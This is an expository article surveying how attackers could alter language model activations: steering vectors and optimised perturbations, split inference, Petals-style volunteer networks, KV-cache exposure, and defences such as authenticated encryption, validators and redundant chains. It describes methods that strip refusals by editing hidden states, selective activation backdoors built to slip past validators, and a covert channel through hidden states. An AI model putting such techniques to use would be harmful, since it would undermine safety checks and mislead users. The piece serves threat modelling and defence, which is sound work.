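# Real-world settings in which attackers could tamper with language model activations

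## What are activations, and who could change them?

Activations are the intermediate numbers that a neural network computes between its input and its output. A large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produces text one small piece at a time and computes a long chain of activations for each piece. Activations exist only while the model runs. The model's weights, the billions of values set during training, stay the same from one request to the next.

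Activation tampering means deliberately altering those intermediate numbers to change the model's output. Each stage of a model works on whatever numbers arrive from the stage before, with no built-in check on where they came from. In *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, Fort (2023) changed the activations of a single token (a word or fragment of a word) and could dictate on the order of 100 tokens of the text that followed.

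Fort could change the model's internals freely, as researchers usually can, but a customer typing into a chat window cannot. Others have partial access: companies that run models for others, volunteers who lend a computer to a shared network, plugin developers, and customers whose programs share one graphics processor. Which of them could reach the activations depends on where the activations are while the model runs.

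### From prompt to answer

A program called a tokenizer cuts the prompt into tokens and replaces each one with its number in a fixed vocabulary. The model's embedding layer is in effect a large lookup table that turns each token number into a vector, a list of several thousand values. The model works only with vectors from this point until the end.

The vectors pass through a stack of layers, also called transformer blocks. *Distributed Inference and Fine-tuning of Large Language Models Over The Internet* (Borzunov, Ryabinin and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the volunteer-run system Petals, lists the usual parts of a layer. Self-attention mixes in information from other tokens. A feed-forward network transforms each token's vector on its own, and normalisation keeps the values in a workable range. A residual connection adds the result to the incoming vector instead of replacing it,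 so each token has one running vector that every layer reads from and adds to.

That running vector, at a given layer, is the token's hidden state. "Activation" can refer to any intermediate value, but the hidden state is the one that most tampering research targets. Xing, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Fusion Jailbreak*, write the step from one layer to the next as

$$h_i^{(l+1)} = \mathrm{Block}_l\left(h_1^{(l)}, \dots, h_i^{(l)}\right)$$

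where *i* counts tokens and *l* counts layers. The formula shows how far a change spreads. If someone alters the hidden state of token 5 at layer 10, the change affects token 5 in every higher layer, and it affects token 6 and all later tokens there too. It cannot affect tokens 1 to 4, because each token's computation uses only itself and the tokens before it. Nor can it affect layers 1 to 9, at least until the model picks a different next word and the following pass starts from different text.

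After the last layer, the output head converts the final token's hidden state into one score for every entry in the vocabulary. A selection rule then picks the next token, either by taking the highest-scoring one or by drawing at random with weights based on the scores. The new token is added to the text, and the embedding layer turns it into a vector that goes through the layers in turn.

Engineers divide this work into two phases, which *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (Li, Wang and Chen, 2026) describes step by step. In prefill, the model processes the whole prompt in one pass or a few. In decode, it produces one token per pass. A 500-token answer therefore takes about 500 passes, and each is a chance for someone with access to the running computation to interfere.

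Decode would be very slow if the model had to reprocess all the earlier text for each new token. It avoids this because of how attention works. In each layer, the model multiplies a token's vector by three weight matrices to get a query, a key and a value. It compares the new token's query with the keys of all tokens so far, turns the resulting scores into proportions that sum to one, and adds up the values in those proportions:

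$$\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{qK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

Here *q* is the query, *K* and *V* hold all the keys and values so far, and *d* is the length of the query. The keys and values of earlier tokens never change, so the server computes them once and stores them in the KV cache. It writes each entry once and reads it again at every later step (Singh, 2026, *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*).

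For an attacker, the cache differs from a hidden state because it lasts longer. The server discards a hidden state soon after using it but keeps the keys and values computed from it. Xing and colleagues edited hidden states only during prefill, not those of the generated tokens, yet changed whole answers. Someone who can write to the cache directly does not need to touch the running computation. Servers once freed the cache when a request ended. According to Li and colleagues, many now keep it for later requests, move it between machines or share it among requests, so there are more places where an attacker might reach it.

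### The sizes in one model

One example is Llama-3.1-8B, an openly available model with about 8 billion weights that Meta described in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). It has 32 layers, and each hidden state holds 4,096 values. Attention runs in parallel units called heads. *AQUA* (2025) lists 32 query heads and 8 key-value heads per layer, each of length 128. Each value takes two bytes when stored as a 16-bit number.

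One token's hidden state at the boundary between two layers thus takes

4,096 × 2 = 8,192 bytes, or 8 KiB.

The cache has to hold a key and a value for each of the 8 key-value heads in each of the 32 layers. *KV-LTM* (2026) gives the sum for one token:

2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 131,072 bytes, or 128 KiB.

The first 2 is for the key and the value, and the last 2 is for the two bytes per number. For a prompt of 1,024 tokens, 8 MiB crosses each layer boundary during prefill and 128 MiB accumulates in the cache. At the model's maximum of 128K tokens, the cache reaches 16 GiB, roughly the size of the weights. In this model, four query heads share one set of keys and values. The cache would be four times larger if each head had its own.

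These figures differ considerably for other model designs. Llama-3-70B needs 320 KiB of cache per token, while Singh calculates that DeepSeek-V2, which stores compressed keys and values, needs 69,120 bytes (67.5 KiB). Borzunov and colleagues put the traffic across a layer boundary at 24 KiB per token for GPT-3, which has 12,288 values per hidden state.

These sizes largely determine where activations go. Hidden states take only a few kilobytes per token, which is small enough to send over a home internet connection, so a model's first layers can practically run on one computer and the rest on another. Hidden states are therefore exposed mostly in transit. The cache of keys and values is too large to be an obvious choice for sending at every step. It also strains a graphics processor's own memory, so operators move parts of it to ordinary memory, disks and other servers, and it is exposed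 mostly in storage.

### The ladder of access

It helps to rank attackers by the earliest point at which they have something better than text to work with.

| Access | What the attacker can change | Who ordinarily has it | How long a change lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | The text the model reads | Any user; anyone whose documents or web pages the model reads | While the text stays in the conversation |
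| Input embeddings | The vectors entering the first layer | Users of servers that accept vectors | While the vectors stay in the conversation |
| Activations | Hidden states or cached keys and values, at some or all layers | Whoever controls the running software or the memory it uses | One request, or longer if the server reuses the cache |
| Weights | The model itself | Holders of the model file; customers of fine-tuning services, within limits | Every request until someone restores a clean copy |

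Someone limited to prompts can select only from the vectors in the embedding layer, which has one per token. In *Soft Prompt Threats*, Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024) optimised the input vectors directly, which let them use vectors that correspond to no word. They attacked models running on their own hardware, but some servers accept such input over a network. vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, has an option to accept embeddings in place of text. NVIDIA documents the same feature in its Dynamo serving software, where an embedding request skips the tokenizer and the embedding layer and goes straight into the transformer layers.

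Full write access to activations gives an attacker more control, because they can intervene at any layer and after any token. *Activation Surgery* (2026) considers this access realistic for models running on someone's own workstation, a self-hosted server, a customised serving program, or research and engineering systems where developers routinely attach code to inspect intermediate values. Standard interfaces to closed models don't provide this access, a limitation Xing and colleagues acknowledge for their own attack.

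The ladder is a simplification, because a higher rung does not always include the ones below it. A customer who fine-tunes a model through a company's public service changes its weights but doesn't see its activations. A volunteer who runs 8 of Llama-3.1-8B's 32 layers can alter every hidden state that passes through them, but holds only part of the model and may never see the prompt as text.

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, sorts attackers on generative AI by four capabilities: control of training data, the ability to query the model, control of resources the model will read, such as web pages, and control of the model's parameters. An attacker like that volunteer, who changes activations while the model runs but leaves the parameters alone, fits none of these well.

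Being able to read activations doesn't necessarily mean being able to change them, and read access is often easier to get. Monitoring tools and activation logs provide copies, and altering a copy doesn't affect the answer unless the server later loads it back in. Reading can still compromise privacy. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) warns that the vectors passed between parts of a split model can allow an observer to reconstruct the prompt, even though they look like gibberish. Encrypting the link or adding noise to the vectors may help protect privacy, but neither stops a machine that legitimately receives the vectors from sending on different ones.

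Some attacks require both reading activations and changing them. *Your Model Is Leaking* (2026) studies a way of smuggling information out through hidden states. The sender must have altered the serving code, while the receiver only needs to see hidden states, through exported caches, logs or a monitor. Papers that mention only "access to activations" can leave it unclear whether the attacker can change activations, which tampering requires, or only read them.

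### Two kinds of attacker

Two kinds of attacker can use the same technique. The first is a user who wants output the model would refuse to give, such as instructions for making a weapon. NIST calls this misuse enablement. The user is attacking the model's restrictions, and any victims are outside the system. The second is an outsider who wants to harm a user by making the model give them a false answer, insert a flaw into their code, or stop working. NIST classifies false answers and inserted flaws as integrity violations, and stopping the model as an availability breakdown.

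Much of the laboratory work concerns the first kind. Xing and colleagues measure how often a model complies with harmful requests after they edit its hidden states, and they state that their attacker represents a compromised or researcher-controlled system, not a remote user. Such results show how fragile refusals are, but they provide little evidence about whether a stranger could corrupt the answers of a hospital's or bank's model, because the stranger would first have to gain access to the system running it.

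The distinction also affects which defences can work. Someone running an open model on their own computer can switch off any check in the software, so only a change to the model itself might stop them. When the attacker is an outsider, the machine's owner also wants to stop the attack and can use ordinary security measures.

### Four questions about plausibility

Four questions can be put to any setting in which someone might tamper with activations:

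1. What access does the attacker need?
2. Does that access already permit something easier?
3. What has anyone shown on real systems?
4. Who is harmed?

They draw on an older argument about adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model err. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) criticized many papers for defending against attackers whom nobody had described. They asked researchers to state what an attacker wants, knows and can do, and to give at least one convincing example of a real situation that fits. They added that if the attacker has an easier way to reach the same goal, the research may be missing what matters for that system's security.

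Someone who can rewrite a language model's hidden states because they administer the server can usually also swap the model, change the prompt or edit the reply, all of which take less skill. Raymond Chen (2024) describes a similar case in *It rather involved being on the other side of this airtight hatchway*. Someone had reported a supposed flaw in Windows that let an attacker take control of a program by overwriting a value in its memory. But the demonstration began by obtaining full rights over that program, and anyone with those rights could have inserted their own code instead, so the real flaw, if there was one, lay in whatever had granted the access.

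Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, applied this reasoning to published attacks on machine learning. They noted that an intruder who could alter a medical scan to make a model misread it could more easily change the patient's record. They also separated three grades of evidence that papers often conflate: a purely academic test on curated data, a test by academics against a production system, and a weakness that its discoverers reported and the owner fixed. They concluded that most companies should spend on ordinary security before trying to make models robust. They made exceptions for models that had already leaked in a breach and for products that customers could take apart at home.

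The argument works best for an attacker with complete control, but several of the parties who might tamper with activations have much less. Someone who can flip a few bits in a shared graphics processor cannot swap the model or edit the reply. Activations may be the only thing such an attacker can change, so the second question has to be answered case by case.

An attacker with complete control of a model can get past its refusals by fine-tuning it or by manipulating its vectors. Schwinn and colleagues found that attacks on the input embeddings took less computation than fine-tuning, which may sound simpler, and succeeded at least as often. A person misusing their own copy of a model may therefore have reason to work on the vectors instead, though this gives them no power over anyone else's copy.

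vLLM's embedding option shows how differently the questions can come out on a shared server. The attacker needs only permission to send requests to a server whose operator has switched the option on. vLLM's documentation warns that embeddings of the wrong shape may crash the engine, and tells operators to enable the feature for trusted users only. An attacker could exploit this without understanding anything about hidden states, and the people harmed would be all the other customers whose requests that server was handling.

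## What can someone do who can change activations?

Every way of tampering with a hidden state amounts to adding something to it:

$$h' = h + d$$

Here *h* is the hidden state the model computed, *d* is the attacker's change, and *h′* is what the next layer receives. The methods differ in where *d* comes from, which determines what the attacker must know in advance.

The simplest method is to use a steering vector. To make one, the attacker runs the model on two contrasting sets of prompts, such as harmful and harmless requests, records the hidden states at one layer, and subtracts one set's average from the other's. Adding the vector at that layer pushes the model towards one set, and subtracting it pushes towards the other. The attacker can use the same vector for every prompt, so they can prepare it on their own copy of the model and never need to see the victim's request.

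An attacker can get finer control by optimising the perturbation *d*. They choose an output, then adjust *d* step by step using the model's gradients, which measure how each number in *d* affects the likelihood of that output. This requires a copy of the weights and usually advance knowledge of the text the model will be reading.

Substitution replaces the hidden state with one the model computed for a different prompt, so *d* is the difference between the two states. The attacker must run the second prompt through the same model but doesn't have to optimise anything. To swap only some of the values, they may also have to read the current state before writing to it.

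### How much text one token's activations can dictate

In *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations and Tokens*, a later version of the study mentioned earlier, Fort (2025) tested optimised perturbations on eight models with 33 million to 2.8 billion weights. Each trial used random tokens as the context and another random sequence, which no model would produce by itself, as the target. Fort altered the vectors of the first few tokens just after the embedding layer, optimised the change for 300 steps, and counted how many target tokens became the model's top choice. Longer targets were harder to produce, and Fort defined the limit as the length at which half the target tokens were still correct.

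That limit grew in proportion to *a*, the number of tokens whose vectors Fort altered:

$$t_{\max} = \kappa a$$

The constant κ, which Fort calls the attack multiplier, ranged from 24 in the 70-million-weight version of Pythia, a family of open research models, to 128 in the 1.4-billion-weight version. In one demonstration, the prompt was "A simple math problem: 1 + 2 =". Changing 25 of the 1,024 values in the first token's vector made the model answer "turtle", and changing all 1,024 made it recite a 40-token poem.

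Replacing words achieved far less. In the 70-million-weight model, Fort needed about eight input tokens to force a single output token, so each position in the prompt was worth roughly 200 times more to someone who could write vectors. The reason is mostly the amount of information involved. A vector of *d* values (a count here, not the change in the first formula) with *p* bits each holds *dp* bits, while a choice from a vocabulary of *V* tokens carries only log₂*V*. Fort divides the bits an attacker controls by the bits of output they determine:

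$$\chi = \frac{dp}{\kappa \log_2 V}$$

For the 1.4-billion-weight Pythia this gives

2,048 × 16 / (128.4 × 15.62) ≈ 16.3 input bits per output bit.

Altering vectors took between 15 and 25 bits per output bit in the Pythia models and 49 in Microsoft's Phi-1. In the smallest Pythia, replacing words took only about 8 bits per output bit, compared with 22 for altering vectors. Altering vectors was therefore less efficient per bit, but it gives an attacker many more bits to work with.

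Fort's multiplier overstates exact control because half the target tokens may be wrong at the limit. Fort's procedure also gives the model the correct earlier tokens when it predicts each target token, whereas a model generating freely has to continue from its own output, including any mistakes.

Later work on text compression found even more control in newer models. Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, optimised one input vector to make a model reproduce a given text with at least 99% accuracy. Llama-3.1-8B managed 1,568 tokens from books, or 792 tokens of random words. The 1.4-billion-weight Pythia managed 139 random tokens, close to Fort's figure. By Fort's measure, the random-word result for Llama works out at

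4,096 × 16 / (792 × 17) ≈ 4.9 input bits per output bit.

Random dictionary words are somewhat easier to predict than random tokens, but the gap is large enough to suggest that Fort's range of 15 to 25 doesn't apply to newer models.

Kuratov and colleagues also supplied the correct earlier tokens when scoring, which can greatly overstate how much text a vector reproduces. In *Progressive Cramming*, Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) found that vectors scoring 99.96% this way on 1,568-token passages reproduced only 40% of the tokens on average when Llama-3.1-8B had to continue from its own output. They then lengthened the target one token at a time and stopped when they could no longer get every token right. The resulting vectors reproduced 1,438 tokens exactly on average, provided the model always picked its most likely next token, so altering one 8 KiB vector can determine roughly a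 thousand words of output.

This kind of control is crude. When Tarasov and colleagues put such a vector before ordinary test questions and had the model write out its answers, performance collapsed almost entirely. An attacker could use such a vector to replace an answer with prepared text, but probably not to make the model solve a user's problem competently except for one deliberate flaw.

### Removing refusals

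Most tampering studies instead target the model's refusal to answer harmful requests. A fixed vector can be enough to suppress it. Zhang and Sun (2026), in *Differentiated Directional Intervention*, argue that hidden states have separate directions for recognising a harmful request and for refusing it. At a single layer, they removed the hidden state's component along the refusal direction, then subtracted a fixed amount of the harm direction. An automated judge rated the attack successful on up to 97.88% of harmful requests with models such as Llama-2. The attack leaves the weights unchanged, so checking the model file would not reveal it.

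The attacker may not even need a meaningful direction. In *Probing the Safety Robustness of LLMs in Latent Space*, Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026) added random noise to the hidden states of 12 open models, one layer at a time, scaling it to match the normal mean and spread of values at that layer. They call this the Activation Steering Attack. They tested it on 100 requests from AdvBench, a standard collection of harmful prompts. Without noise, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave unsafe answers to 18% of the requests. For 92% of the requests, there was at least one layer where adding noise produced an unsafe answer.

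The 92% figure counts an attack as successful if it works at any layer, with a separate attempt at each. The best single layer yielded 42%. Two other draws of random noise yielded 56% and 65%. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a much larger model, went from 11% to 77% counting any layer and to 33% at the best one. A stronger version of the attack, which uses gradients to choose the direction, reached 99% and 82% on the 8-billion-weight model.

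These rates depend on what counts as an unsafe answer. In a separate check, the automated judge agreed with human labels on 79 of 100 answers, and one of the paper's successful examples is a single sentence announcing a bomb-making guide, with no instructions. In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues also steered models in random directions, and harmful compliance rose from 0% to between 1% and 13%. Random changes seem to weaken refusals, but how often they do so depends heavily on the set-up.

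*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) reports that steering for an unrelated purpose can have the same effect, because steering vectors partly overlap with the refusal direction. In *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface* (2026), Aidakhmetov, Crisostomi and colleagues deliberately planted such an overlap in steering data meant for others to use.

*Activation Surgery* used substitution and a stricter standard of success. It paired each harmful request with a harmless "twin" that changed as few words as possible, such as asking how to make a book instead of a bomb. It ran both through the model and compared the hidden states of the last prompt token, layer by layer. Where the two differed most, it replaced values in the harmful run with the twin's, sometimes blended with the originals, and let the next layer compute from the altered state before making the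 next swap. The model answered the harmless question if too much was copied, and still refused if too little was.

The main test covered all 520 AdvBench requests on Llama-4-Scout, an open model from Meta. The researchers tried 32 settings per request, had a language model rank the promising answers, and read the top three themselves. They counted a request as a success only if at least one of those three answers gave substantive, usable help. The success rate was 32.8% with the attack and 7.1% without it. For requests about weapons and killing, the rate rose from zero to 24.1%.

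The 7.1% baseline comes from one answer per request, while the attack had 32 attempts, so some of the difference may come from the extra attempts. Trying up to three twins raised the success rate on cyberattack requests from 39.8% to 69.1%. Because success depends on effort, the paper warns against reading much into raw percentages or comparing them between papers. Its lower figure doesn't show that substitution is weaker than a steering vector.

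### Changing answers without breaking the model

An outsider who wants to harm someone else's users gains little by removing the model's refusals, and more by making it mislead people while still sounding normal. *Steering in the Shadows* (Xu, Abaimov and colleagues, 2025) describes a method aimed at this kind of change. The paper identifies a region of the network where small, well-aimed changes to the hidden states grow as the model generates text. Its method, sensitivity-scaled steering, anchors the change at the start-of-text token, limits its total size, and concentrates it on the most sensitive layers and tokens.

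Experiments on several open models produced large shifts in four traits: "evil", hallucination (making things up), sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and sentiment. The text stayed coherent and the models largely kept their general abilities, so a user would see few signs that anything was wrong, unlike with the recited texts in the compression experiments.

Some behaviours are much easier to steer than others. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), hallucination, deception and power seeking were among the easiest to amplify, and hallucination rose by 60 points on the study's trait score. Steering often failed to enforce detailed formatting rules, such as starting every sentence with a vowel. A fixed vector can probably make a model less truthful in general, but there is little reason to expect it to insert one particular false dose into a medical answer. An attacker would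 need to know the request and use an optimised perturbation to do that.

### The access these studies assume

All these researchers worked on open models, but their assumptions about the attacker differ, as do the real settings they mention.

| Study | What the attacker must be able to do | Deployments the authors name |
|---|---|---|
| Fort | Compute gradients; write to the vectors just after the embedding layer | Retrieval systems and multimodal models that insert vectors directly |
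| Zhang and Sun | Read hidden states at any layer; write at one layer during each run | Publicly available open models |
| Gu and colleagues | Write at a chosen layer; compute gradients for the stronger version | None; they present the attack as a test of robustness |
| Xu and colleagues | Write at selected layers and tokens | Deployments with full access to the model, and supply chains |
| *Activation Surgery* | Read and write at every layer while the model processes the prompt | Self-hosted models and customised serving software |

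*Amnesia* (2026), another attack on hidden states, likewise starts from full access to the model's internals.

Fort gives the most specific examples. Some retrieval systems insert documents into the model as vectors, without converting them back to text, so whoever controls the retrieval pipeline can choose those vectors. Some models that accept images similarly insert vectors that encode a picture. The image example is weaker because a user normally supplies the picture and a separate network computes the vectors from it, so the user can influence the vectors but can't set them freely the way Fort did.

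In the settings that *Activation Surgery* lists, the attacker often has easier options than changing activations. The paper rules out fine-tuning by assuming that the attacker has little computing power or training data, and Zhang and Sun do the same. But someone who controls the model can also permanently remove the refusal direction from the weights, a technique called abliteration.

For an outsider with only partial access, Fort's results give a rough idea of how quickly control shrinks. The full formula is

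$$t_{\max} = \frac{\kappa f a}{n}$$

where *f* is the fraction of each vector's values the attacker can change and *n* is the number of different contexts in which one perturbation has to work. Control over a quarter of the values gives about a quarter of the output length. When a single perturbation had to force a different target in each of eight contexts, the limit for the 1.4-billion-weight Pythia fell from 124 tokens to 17. Distance mattered less. In the smallest Pythia, up to 100 tokens of other text between the altered token and the output made no visible difference, and after 2,000 tokens the attacker could still determine about 8 tokens.

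Even in the eight-context test, Fort knew every context in advance. Someone tampering with a stranger's request may not know its contents and would then have to use a fixed vector or random noise.

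## Can activations be altered when a model is split across machines?

Someone whose only access to a split model is running one of its machines can still alter activations. In split inference, each machine runs some of the layers and passes hidden states to the next, so its operator can send altered ones without breaking into anything. Encrypting the links between machines keeps out only people who don't run one of them.

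### Two ways to split a model

In the simplest arrangement, a user's device turns the prompt into vectors, runs the first few layers and sends the hidden states to a cloud server, which runs the rest. *What Does the Server See?* (Fan and Wang, 2026) gives two main reasons for this split besides saving work on the device: the cloud doesn't receive the prompt as text, and a company can serve a model while keeping most of its weights secret. In the version the paper describes, the server also holds the output head and picks the next token.

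Other designs also run the final layers on the local device. *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (Cunningham, 2026) describes one built around Mistral 7B, an open model with 32 layers. A local graphics card ran the embedding layer, the first two layers, the last two layers and the output head, and a rented cloud machine ran the 28 layers in between. For each new token, the local machine sent a hidden state of about 8 KB to the cloud and received another back. The cloud kept the KV cache for its own layers. Over a connection with a round trip of about 80 milliseconds, the system produced roughly 9 tokens a second.

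*Efficient and Privacy Aware Edge Cloud Collaborative Inference for Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) splits the model between a device and the cloud. The device computes the embeddings, and the cloud runs the transformer layers. They share the output head, and each scores the vocabulary using its own part of the final hidden state. The device then adds the two sets of scores and picks a token.

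In the second arrangement, many strangers each run part of the model. In Petals, a volunteer system that Borzunov and colleagues introduced, the user's machine (the client) keeps only the embedding layer and the output head, which make up less than 3% of the weights of BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters. Other people's machines (the workers) each hold a run of consecutive layers and list their layers and speed in a shared directory. The client looks for the fastest chain of workers that covers the whole model. Each worker runs its layers and sends the result to the next worker, with a copy to the client. If a worker disconnects, the client uses its stored copies to rebuild the lost KV cache on a replacement. In one test, 14 machines across Europe and North America ran BLOOM at about 0.8 tokens a second.

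| Design | On the user's machine | On other machines | Who picks the next token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and Wang | Embedding layer, first layers | Remaining layers, output head | The server |
| Cunningham | Embedding layer, first and last layers, output head | Middle layers | The user's machine |
| Li, Liu and colleagues | Embedding layer, part of the output head | Transformer layers, rest of the output head | The user's machine |
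| Petals | Embedding layer, output head | Transformer layers, spread over several workers | The user's machine |

### Someone on the network

Someone who controls a router or a wireless link between two of these machines could change unprotected hidden states in transit. *Noise-Aware Misclassification Attack Detection in Collaborative DNN Inference* (Yousefi and Debroy, 2026) studies this kind of tampering in image classifiers rather than language models. In its set-up, a small device such as a camera runs the first layers and a nearby server runs the rest, often over an unsecured connection. The attacker uses a neural network to generate intermediate values that make the server name the wrong object.

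They first tried an existing type of detector, trained only on normal values. With clean transmission, it classified 96.9% of cases correctly and wrongly flagged 0.4% of the normal ones. Bursts of random interference reduced its accuracy to 83.5% and raised false alarms to 30.1%. The classifier itself lost only 0.57 percentage points of accuracy under interference they call severe. Their own detector, which allows for the expected noise, reached up to 90% AUROC (50% is chance and 100% is perfect). These rates provide little evidence about language models, which generate long texts token by token instead of giving one label.

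Authenticated encryption is a much simpler defence against a network attacker than detection. The sender uses a secret key to scramble each message and compute a short tag from it. The receiver checks the tag and rejects the message if anything has changed. Li, Liu and colleagues use AES-GCM, a standard form of authenticated encryption, and tie each message to its session so that an attacker cannot easily pass off an old message as new. An attacker without the key can still delay or block messages, but can't choose what the next layer receives.

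This defence doesn't stop the cloud, the workers or the user from tampering, because they all hold keys. A worker has to decrypt the hidden states before it can compute with them, and it then encrypts its own output for the next machine. The tag confirms which machine sent that output and that nobody changed it on the way, but a worker could send random numbers with a valid tag. *The Blind Spots of Detection* (Shi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) assumes authenticated links between all the machines, and a single malicious worker in its experiments could still silence the model.

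In Petals, a worker sends its output to both the client and the next worker, and those two can compare checksums, which are short fingerprints of the data. This check catches a worker that sends them different values, but not one that sends the same wrong values to both, so it could give a false sense of security.

### The cloud

What a dishonest cloud gains from altering activations depends largely on who picks the next token. In Fan and Wang's version, the server picks it, so it can replace the answer with any text without altering any hidden states. The user is in much the same position as a customer of any hosted model.

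With Li, Liu and colleagues' design, the cloud doesn't have the final choice, but it supplies part of every score:

$$z = z_{\text{device}} + z_{\text{cloud}}$$

Here *z* is the list of scores from which the device picks a token. The cloud's operator can favor a particular word by returning a higher score for it. The design limits the range of the scores, but the cloud itself applies the limit. The device also tells the cloud how many KV cache entries to use at most for each request, but the cloud holds the cache, so a dishonest operator could ignore the instruction.

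In Cunningham's scheme, the cloud operator sees only hidden states. The hidden states it returns pass through two more layers and the output head on the user's device, so the operator would need to know those parts to dictate particular words. Anyone can download Mistral 7B, and Cunningham points out that the scheme's privacy depends on the user having changed the published layers that run locally. If the user hasn't, the operator can work out in advance what any altered hidden state would make the device write. The operator could also run a modified copy of the 28 layers it hosts, such as one fine-tuned to give bad advice. That is probably easier than calculating changes to activations for each request, and the user would have no simple way to tell the difference.

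Neither design defends against this. Li, Liu and colleagues assume that the cloud follows the protocol, even if it tries to learn the user's text. Cunningham makes the same assumption but acknowledges that a malicious cloud could return corrupted activations. Cunningham suggests cryptographic checks, or running the same request with several providers, but leaves both for other work.

Most research on split inference concerns what the machines can read, so it commonly assumes a machine that is curious but follows the protocol. Luo, Yu and Xiao (2025), in *Prompt Inference Attack on Distributed Large Language Model Inference Frameworks*, studied a participant in a Petals-style network who never tampers. The participant reconstructed prompts with over 90% accuracy in two of three settings, and usually over 50% in the third, where it could make few queries and had no sample text. Fan and Wang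 also assume a server that doesn't tamper. It searches for input vectors that would reproduce the hidden states it received, and it recovered more than 90% of the tokens on every model they tested. Cunningham's attacker recovered about 59% of tokens when the device kept the first two layers, and 35% when it kept the first eight. Politis and Pappas (2026), in *LLM-Attack Suite*, likewise centre on an attacker who only observes, and report 94.2% on GPT-2, a small older model. Qu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Inversion Attack against Collaborative Inference of Large Language Models*, also concentrate on privacy. Huang and colleagues warn that adding enough noise to hide the words usually turns the output into gibberish. Yousefi and Debroy describe tampering as underexplored by comparison. Research on reading prompts is still relevant to tampering, because an attacker who can reconstruct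 a prompt can also tailor a change to it.

### A worker in a volunteer network

Petals lets anyone add or remove a machine at any time. The standard software assigns a new machine to the layers where the network is slowest, but someone who has modified the software could presumably choose which layers to run. Each machine also measures and reports its own speed, and clients favor fast chains of machines, so an attacker might attract more requests by overstating their machine's speed.

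Long chains increase the risk. If 5% of workers were malicious and clients chose among them at random, the chance of at least one in a chain of ten would be

$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40$$

or 40%. Real clients choose by speed, so the true figure could be higher or lower.

Activations are a malicious worker's main means of attack, because it never receives the prompt as text and can't edit the reply. It could change the weights of the layers it hosts, but the rest of the network would receive only the resulting activations. Volunteer networks mostly serve open models, as Shi and colleagues note, so the worker can download the layers it doesn't host and calculate how a change will affect the final answer.

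The effects of tampering can also persist after the responsible worker disconnects. If a worker alters the hidden states of the prompt, the KV caches of the workers after it reflect the altered states. The client also stores these states as a record of what it sent to the next stage. Petals uses this record to recover from crashes. If one of the later workers fails, the client rebuilds the cache on a replacement from the record, so the new cache reflects the altered states too.

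Borzunov and colleagues discuss dishonest workers in an appendix. They suggest that a worker might want to influence other people's outputs or, if Petals ever introduces rewards, collect them without doing the computation. They mainly propose running validators, machines that send test requests to workers and ban those that return wrong results. The tests would have to look like ordinary requests, or a worker could behave well only when tested. Borzunov and colleagues accept that users would still sometimes receive wrong outputs before a validator caught the dishonest worker.

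How soon a cheating worker fails a validator's test depends on how often it cheats. A worker that skips its computation on every request would fail the first test. One that tampers with a random 1% of requests would pass 50 tests with probability 0.99^50, or about 61%. A worker that tampers only when a particular topic or phrase appears might never fail, since the validator's tests would have to include that topic or phrase.

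Su, Zhang and colleagues presented an attack of this selective kind, ActivationBackdoor, at the KDD conference in 2026. It uses conditional activation steering, in which the attacker pushes the hidden states in a chosen direction only when some condition holds. Shi and colleagues point to two limits of the work: the method doesn't explicitly try to keep the change small, and the detection tests centred on BadActs, a defence that looks for statistically unusual activations. A worker could produce activations that look normal but are wrong for the input it received. Catching this requires checking the computation itself, and Su and colleagues' evidence on stealth doesn't cover such checks.

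Cihangiroglu and Nocera addressed malicious workers in July 2026, in *Integrity of peer-to-peer distributed LLM inference under malicious nodes*. Shi and colleagues group that study with work that compares activations against reference values and traces a fault to the machine that caused it. Tracing matters in an open network because a client has to identify the responsible machine to exclude it from the next chain.

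Borzunov and colleagues also propose that the client send the same request through two or more chains with no workers in common and compare the results. This should work better than validators against a selective attack, because the comparison uses the real request, including whatever triggers the attack. It at least doubles the computation. With only two chains, a mismatch shows that something went wrong but not in which chain. In the 5% example above, both chains would contain a malicious worker about 16% of the time, but those workers would also have to make matching changes to go unnoticed, which one person running many workers could arrange.

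For sensitive data, Borzunov and colleagues recommend using only trusted workers or setting up a private network with the same software. Their aim is privacy, but this also keeps out strangers who might tamper with activations. A group of university labs could share a large model this way, and their main risk would be one of their own machines being compromised.

### The user who holds the first layers

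With an ordinary hosted model, the provider turns text into vectors, so every hidden state comes from some prompt. In a split model, the user's device does that step. Mistral 7B has a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, so a device that runs the first two layers with unmodified software can produce only about 32,000 different hidden states for the first token of a prompt. The device sends each hidden state to the cloud as 4,096 numbers. A user who modifies the software can send values that no prompt would produce, and the provider's layers will process them like any others.

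The user can do this without the provider's weights, either by making a steering vector with just the layers they hold or by swapping in values from a harmless prompt. It is uncertain how well either method would work, because researchers in the refusal studies described earlier could choose among many layers, while this user can intervene only at the boundary, which may come after just two layers.

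An optimised perturbation is harder to make because the user needs gradients, which depend on layers they don't have. They could estimate the gradients by sending many slightly different vectors and watching how the answers change, but each hidden state has thousands of values to explore.

Petals is designed to remove that obstacle. It lets users train soft prompts, which are learned input vectors that don't correspond to words, and its workers process these like ordinary activations. During training, the workers also calculate gradients through their own layers and send them back. A Petals user can therefore optimise vectors for a model too large for their own computer. In tests with BLOOM, this backward pass processed 42 to 85 tokens a second, so an attack needing a few hundred steps on a short prompt looks feasible.

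This does little harm in Petals, whose models anyone can download and attack elsewhere. A company with a secret model would take a bigger risk by offering training this way, because its customers could optimise attacks on the model without obtaining the weights.

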